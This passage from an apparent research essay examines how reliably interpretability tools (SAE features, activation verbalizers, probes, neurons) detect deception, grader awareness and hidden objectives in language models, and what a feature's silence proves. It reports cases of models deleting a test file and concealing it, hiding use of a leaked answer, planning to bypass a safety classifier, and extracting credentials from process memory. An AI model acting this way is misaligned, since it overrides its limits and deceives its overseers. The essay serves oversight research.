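The paper applied this test to film reviews, using the 512 features with the highest average activation in a small model's SAE. It selected 129 of them as carrying information about whether a review was positive, and concluded that the other 75% were noise or spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because a feature could carry a signal too weak for the test to detect. The 10% limit also assumes that feature activations roughly follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful because most activations are zero.

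An auditor who searches a transcript's active features for anything suspicious is likely to find something even if the transcript is honest. If 1,000 features have alarming labels and each fires in 1% of honest transcripts, ten of them will fire in an honest transcript on average. A feature's firing is much better evidence if the auditor chose that feature in advance.

### How Anthropic filtered its alarms

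Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, describes a large-scale attempt to find real problems among such alarms. The researchers monitored transcripts from the model's training in several steps:

1. They listed concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking and distress, and used contrasting pairs of texts to find matching SAE features. They later added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.
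2. They recorded each feature's highest activation in a transcript, and flagged the transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
3. They used Claude to group the flagged transcripts, and removed groups in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction.
4. They filtered the rest for notable or worrying behavior and reviewed the most concerning groups by hand.

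The threshold limits each feature to flagging about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set. With many features, the false alarms add up, so the pipeline relies mostly on later steps to separate them from real problems. Those steps could also discard real cases, such as a model misleading its user while writing a story. Anthropic reports examples rather than error rates, so the pipeline's overall accuracy is unknown.

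In one flagged transcript, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria. A reviewer can confirm this from the model's commands without relying on the feature's label.

It is harder to confirm what the model thought of its own actions. In another transcript, the model had to delete some files but had no deletion tool because of a bug, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as it considered this. Anthropic describes the model as representing the restriction it was ignoring as morally wrong, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that the model went ahead with an action it "perceived as shameful". Both descriptions are reverse inferences from the active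 feature to the model's view of its own act. The feature might respond to any account of someone doing what they shouldn't, even if the model doesn't condemn what it is doing.

In one case from Anthropic's investigation of overly aggressive actions, a safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to get around it. It would leave a place for the flag and tell the user in a comment to supply it when launching the script. As the model wrote the comment, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although none of these appeared in the text.

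Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the bypassing of a check, but not a belief that bypassing it was wrong. It had also used an activation verbalizer, the same kind of tool as the natural language autoencoders in the Mythos 5 investigation. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate, and included the phrase "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". Activation verbalizers can make things up, so its descriptions don't establish that the model was innocent. The features were still useful, because they pointed to a real attempt to get around a safeguard. The classifier caught that attempt too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

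### Amplifying a feature can suppress the act

Steering can also test a label. If a feature promotes unsafe actions, amplifying it should make them more common and suppressing it should make them rarer. Some features pass such tests. When Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature for regret and sadness, Llama turned a cheerful opening about summer into a gloomy one. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), suppression steering changed some of Llama 3.1 70B's fabricated answers to honest ones, far more than random steering did, though the number of scenarios was small.

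Anthropic found a more complicated pattern in a session where Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change. After the user insisted that the model had managed this before, it searched for the credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" fired on and off throughout and was most active when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

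When the researchers replayed the session and amplified this feature, the model searched for credentials much less. It often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, because the model didn't consider reading the memory and tried ordinary methods instead.

Anthropic found that amplifying other features connected with transgressive actions also suppressed those actions. In some settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic explains this by proposing that the features represent both the action and its bad connotations, so a little amplification makes the action more salient and a lot triggers refusal. In support, it notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative. The similarity was slight, however,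 with a cosine of 0.13 for the top three.

If Anthropic is right, when such a feature fires, the model could be about to do something unsafe or about to refuse. If the feature fires equally often in both cases, it would help an auditor find transcripts in which an unsafe action came up, but not identify the ones in which the model took that action.

Steering is an imperfect test of what a feature does when it fires naturally. Anthropic added the feature's direction at every token, whereas the feature may fire on only a few. Steering also failed to stop lies in the party game, and that result was similarly hard to interpret. A surprising steering result is a good reason to doubt a feature's label, but getting the expected result doesn't prove that the feature plays the same role in ordinary use.

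### Claims of experience when deception features are suppressed

Steering can also force a feature off, which raises the question of whether a model can be trusted when its "deception" features are suppressed. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) tried this on Llama 3.3 70B in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told the model to focus on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious in that moment and urged it to answer honestly. In each trial, they steered two to four features with labels about deception or role-play.

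When Berg and colleagues suppressed features related to role-play, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials, compared with 16% when they amplified the features. If the claims were role-play, amplifying these features should produce more such claims. Berg and colleagues suggest that, taken at face value, the result implies that models may be role-playing when they *deny* having experiences. They don't claim that the models are conscious.

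They supported this reading by steering the same features on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness scores averaged 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This is some evidence that the features are related to truthfulness in general. But the comparison doesn't show that suppression made the model more truthful than usual, and a score of 0.44 gives little reason to trust its answer to a much harder question.

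Suppressing a feature also differs from observing that it is silent. Berg and colleagues suppressed features by giving them negative values, which the usual kinds of SAE never produce. If a feature was already at zero, this pushed the model's activations in the direction opposite to the feature's. The result may be an unusual state rather than the model's ordinary state without deception.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested the denials more directly. They trained classifiers on a model's activations to predict the true answer to a question even when instructions made the model give the wrong one. Their most reliable classifier also detected apparent lies when models denied knowing about fraud or hacking. On questions about the models' own sentience, its predictions mostly matched their denials.

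They also tried a self-referential prompt similar to the one Berg and colleagues used. It raised the average probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to "yes" from 0.22 to 0.45, but the classifier's estimate rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. If the prompt had brought out a belief the model was hiding, the classifier should have given a high estimate even without the prompt.

Kaiser and Enderby's argument also relies on an absent signal, though they did test their classifier on lies it ought to catch. The classifier may still miss a kind of lie it has never seen. They didn't steer any features, so the two results could both be right. They suggest that suppressing "deception" features may change what the model believes about itself instead of stopping it from lying.

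Training is another possible explanation. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, argues that training on human feedback shapes what models report about consciousness more than any underlying state does. Suppressing the features might therefore just weaken a trained denial. Berg and colleagues reply that the same steering produced no claims of experience after their other prompts, and had little effect on violent, sexual or other content that training discourages. These are reasonable objections to the simplest version of the explanation, but Berg and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a partial effect of training.

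Even if a denial of consciousness is only a trained response, the claim that replaces it may be no better as evidence. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied a small open model that denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question. When told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Šekrst concludes that neither trained denials nor trained claims are evidence about what the model experiences. Berg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model could imitate the way people write about their experiences without representing this as a performance. Features for deception and role-play would then be silent even without steering, though the model's claims would not be based on any experience.

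The experiment therefore shows that these features influence what the model says about itself, but not that its claims are honest when the features are off. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) warns that methods for amplifying models' reports about themselves could produce "more convincing but unfaithful self-reports".

### When firing outweighs silence

Firing is stronger evidence than silence when a feature's sensitivity and false-positive rate add up to less than 1, which is an easy condition to meet. A feature that fires on 40% of deceptive transcripts and 30% of honest ones meets it, but its firing raises the probability of deception only from 10% to 13%. For its firing to be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio above 10, the same feature would have to fire on fewer than 4% of honest transcripts.

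The comparison can depend on the kind of text. Suppose that, in conversations about fraud, the feature fires on 95% of deceiving transcripts and 90% of honest ones. Firing then raises the probability of deception from 10% to only 10.5%, while silence lowers it to 5.3%. An auditor who relies on firing therefore needs to know the false-positive rate for honest transcripts of similar length and subject, including fiction if the model might be writing any.

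That rate applies only if the auditor chose the feature and its threshold before looking at the transcript. The auditor also has to confirm that the feature responds to deception by the model, since a feature that tracks a word, a topic or the bypassing of a check can fire just as reliably when the model isn't deceiving anyone.

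## How silence is read in audits of models, and what makes it stronger evidence

When a labeled feature stays silent, auditors seldom have a measurement of how often it activates when the state is present, so they have to judge whether the model lacked the state or the tool missed it. Anthropic had to make this judgment about a training episode of Claude Mythos Preview, in which two tools gave conflicting readings about whether the model was thinking about a grader.

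### A grader that only one tool detected

The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

The model never wrote about grading, but Anthropic's activation verbalizer produced descriptions that referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens. One description, just after the deletion, included "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". SAE features for self-aware rule breaking and for illegal or harmful acts were also active, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because the descriptions recurred over so many tokens. It suspected a shortcoming in its SAEs, which were perhaps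 too small to have learned the feature.

This reasoning could be sound. If two tools err independently, an auditor can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a grader this often in 80% of episodes where the model is thinking about one and in 10% of episodes where it isn't, which gives a ratio of 8. Even odds are a fair starting point because, according to the system prompt, most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass. The verbalizer alone then raises the probability of grader awareness from 50% to 89%. The table adds the SAE's silence, with a false-positive rate of 2%.

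| Sensitivity of the SAE to grader awareness | Likelihood ratio of its silence | Probability of grader awareness after both readings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 85% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 77% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 29% |

Anthropic's conclusion holds in the first two rows but not in the third. The system card doesn't report the sensitivity of the grader features, so a reader can't tell which row applies.

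A flaw in the SAE could explain its silence without making the verbalizer's reading more credible. If the model was thinking about a grader, the SAE missed it, but the verbalizer may have been wrong. The prompt mentioned reward, so the activations probably carried that information throughout, and the verbalizer could have misdescribed it as thoughts about a grader. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

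### When discounting silence becomes an excuse

Auditors can't learn anything from silence if they blame the tool whenever its silence is inconvenient. That criticism doesn't fit the grader case very well, because the SAE's silence suggested the reading more flattering to Anthropic, that the model wasn't secretly thinking about its grade. But Anthropic has given silence more weight in other cases.

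In one episode, the model's instructions barred it from reading database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the leak was accidental.

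The rest of the transcript makes this silence somewhat stronger evidence that the model had not planned the leak. Features for cheating and privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared, and features for strategic manipulation fired during the cover-up. So the dictionary had relevant features that could fire in this kind of text, and one of them might well have fired earlier if the model had planned the leak. But these features might respond only to a secret the model already has, in which case a planned leak would not have set them off.

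*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) also relied on a verbalizer's silence. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

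They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. The graphs indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied mainly on its own answer. This explains where the number came from, but not why the model didn't mention the tool's answer.

Anthropic was more cautious about the session in which Mythos Preview searched for credentials. It reported that neither the SAE features nor the verbalizer gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, though both indicated some awareness that the actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary. It didn't conclude that the model thought it was behaving properly. Both tools evidently worked on this transcript, because they picked up that awareness, but this doesn't show that they would also have picked up a judgment that the search was wrong.

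An auditor can discount silence in one case and rely on it in another without being inconsistent, because the features may differ in sensitivity or the other evidence may be stronger in one case. But the same silence must have the same likelihood ratio in comparable cases. If the silence of an SAE's grader features has a ratio of 0.71 when it contradicts the verbalizer, it also has a ratio of 0.71 when the two agree. An auditor who dismissed that silence in the test-deletion episode can't cite it as strong evidence that the model ignored the grader in another coding session.

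The claim that a dictionary is too small can also be tested. If the dictionary lacks the concept, no grader feature should fire even in episodes where the model writes openly about its grader. If one does fire there, the dictionary's size can't explain its silence during the deletion. A larger dictionary for the same layer should also contain a grader feature that fires at roughly the tokens where the verbalizer referred to a grader. If the larger dictionary has a grader feature but it stays silent at those tokens, the auditor should start to doubt the verbalizer instead.

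### A model with a planted objective

The most direct way to test silence as evidence is to use the tool on a model known to have the state. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built such a model from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

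Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit this model with different sets of tools. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited biases in reward models. SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably raise the success rate in any setting. The agents found features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. It would have been wrong to take this silence as evidence that the model had no such objective. Agents with a verbalizer could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

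Bricken and colleagues had already found that the result depends on the SAE's training text. Their agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained on text that lacked them. Someone auditing an ordinary model doesn't know which documents, if any, taught it a bad objective, so they can't make sure the SAE's training text includes them.

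Verbalizer output also depended on the layer. The output of a verbalizer that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, while the output of verbalizers that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. Anthropic's SAE for Mythos Preview also read a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Layers in different models may not correspond, but if the Mythos Preview verbalizer read a different layer from the SAE, that difference could explain the missing grader feature as well as the SAE's size does. If depth is the cause, a larger SAE at the same layer would still lack the feature.

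One planted model is also only one case. If a feature fires on all of n independent known positives, its sensitivity is at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. After 10 positives without a miss, this lower bound is only 0.74, so with a false-positive rate of 2%, silence could have a likelihood ratio as high as 0.26. Getting the ratio below 0.1, the medical convention for strong evidence, takes 30 positives without a miss. Thirty transcripts from a single planted model would not count as 30 independent positives, because they share whatever is peculiar about how that model learned its objective.

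The known positives should also come from the kind of context in which the auditor plans to rely on silence. An experiment on Opus 4.6 suggests how to find known positives for awareness of a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that system prompt, it always gave an odd number. The model was evidently using the information about the reward, so a grader feature that stayed silent here would have missed a real case. But this is a toy problem, very different from a coding session. The effect was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

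For many states, nobody can confirm that a given transcript is a true case. Researchers can still make the state more or less likely and see whether the reading changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use. In all eleven, the share of transcripts in which the verbalizer indicated awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to such awareness, but it doesn't provide a miss rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against reading the verbalizer's percentages as calibrated estimates.

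### Reconstruction error and a second tool

An auditor can make silence more informative by watching a whole family of features, as in the earlier example of five deception features. It also helps to check how well the dictionary reconstructs the particular tokens in question. If u is the direction of the mental state, with length one, the reconstruction error ε on a token satisfies

|ε · u| ≤ ‖ε‖

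so the length of the error limits how much of the state's direction the dictionary can have left out. The limit is not very reassuring. If the error contains 10% of the activation's squared length, the missing part could still be √0.1, or about 32%, as long as the activation itself. And even a perfect reconstruction may carry the state in features with unrelated labels.

A high error is more useful to an auditor. If the error around a suspected lie is well above the dictionary's usual level, the features describe those tokens poorly, so their silence is weaker evidence. Comparing probes, as described earlier, can then show whether the missing information is in ε.

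Comparing different kinds of tools can also help, but agreement between them is hard to interpret without cases where the model is known to have the state. To detect whether Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, Anthropic used its verbalizer and a probe built from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they called the situation a test. The probe was somewhat noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer.

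Both tools may detect real cases but tend to detect different ones, in which case silence in both would be much stronger evidence than silence in only one. Or the probe may be mostly noise, in which case its silence adds almost nothing. Anthropic presented examples that both tools had flagged, which is a sensible way to find real cases but doesn't show how many cases both tools missed.

### What a verbalizer leaves out

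A verbalizer has no fixed list of features, so it can describe a concept that a dictionary lacks. Its silence can still be misleading, because its training resembles that of an SAE. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and a second model R tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

The verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explained 60% to 80% of the variance, so they too have reconstruction error. Each description is only a few snippets long, so a verbalizer may leave out a faint trace of deception that does little to help rebuild the activation.

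The researchers found a clear case of misleading silence in a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail. The model learns that an engineer is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. In some transcripts, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Those transcripts are good known positives for test awareness, yet the verbalizer indicated awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own words did.

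Sampling explains part of the shortfall. The researchers ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If a share p of the tokens would yield a revealing description, the chance that none of the 50 does is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That is about 0.5% when p is 10%, as in the test-deletion episode, but 61% when p is 1% and 95% when p is 0.1%. A larger sample would not have solved the problem entirely, because even at tokens right beside the model's remark about a test, the descriptions did not mention a test.

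Auditors can't easily avoid sampling either, because a verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Verbalizers also confabulate. When the researchers checked descriptions against the original text, claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. This gives some support to Anthropic's trust in the repeated references to a grader. But the check covered only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about what it was thinking.

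Confabulation mainly weakens positive readings. The verbalizer flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts as showing awareness of a test, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A false-positive rate of about 4% hardly affects how strong silence is as evidence, but missed cases can weaken it a lot. In Anthropic's behavioral tests of Mythos Preview, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign that it suspected a test, 7.6% showed some sign and 9.4% were ambiguous. Given the blackmail result, the 83.0% can't be taken as the share of turns in which the model suspected nothing.

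A verbalizer may also be unable to express some information. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. It is therefore worth pairing a verbalizer with an SAE or a probe, since each may detect something the other can't.

### Silence in the model's own neurons

Individual neurons are part of the model itself, so they avoid one cause of misleading silence, the reconstruction error of an SAE. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. The contributions of a layer's neurons add up to everything those neurons write there, with no remainder.

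A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, however, so an auditor has to choose a threshold below which the neuron counts as silent. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore matter little on average, but they could matter much more on rare kinds of text, which may include text in which a model deceives its user.

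The labels have improved, but they still have familiar weaknesses. Descriptions by Tigges and colleagues predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so the figure doesn't show how often a neuron described as tracking deception fires when a model deceives.

A description may also omit what a neuron does to the output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

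A concept can be split among neurons, much as it can among features. Cammarata found that a small image model may use one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

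Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If models spread deception over neurons in the same way, the silence of any one neuron is weak evidence that a model isn't being deceptive, and an auditor again has to find the whole family of neurons.

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors, selecting them by what made them fire and what they added to the output, without training on labeled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received extra training. But harmful text is easier to recognize than deception, so an auditor would still have to measure how often neurons miss deception.

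### Publishing the miss rate

Auditors will probably rely more on internal readings in future. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models write out less of their thinking, auditors who read transcripts will catch fewer problems, and a silent internal monitor may be the main evidence that nothing is wrong.

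A null result is far more useful when the auditor reports its error rates. A reader can calculate almost nothing from "We found no active features for grader awareness." Suppose the auditor instead reported that eight grader features, chosen in advance, stayed silent at every token, and that in earlier tests at least one of them fired in 24 of 30 coding sessions where the model was tracking a grader and in 1 of 50 where it wasn't. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.20 and would lower a 50% prior probability of grader awareness to 17%. A reader who thought the 30 test sessions were too easy could redo the calculation with a lower sensitivity.

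Miss rates need to be measured again as a model changes. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on behavior often changed during Mythos Preview's later training. It also ran its analyses on several early versions of the model, so a miss rate from one version might not have held for the next. Anthropic never used feature activations as a direct training signal. This precaution is important because a model trained against a detector may learn to keep the behavior without activating the detector.
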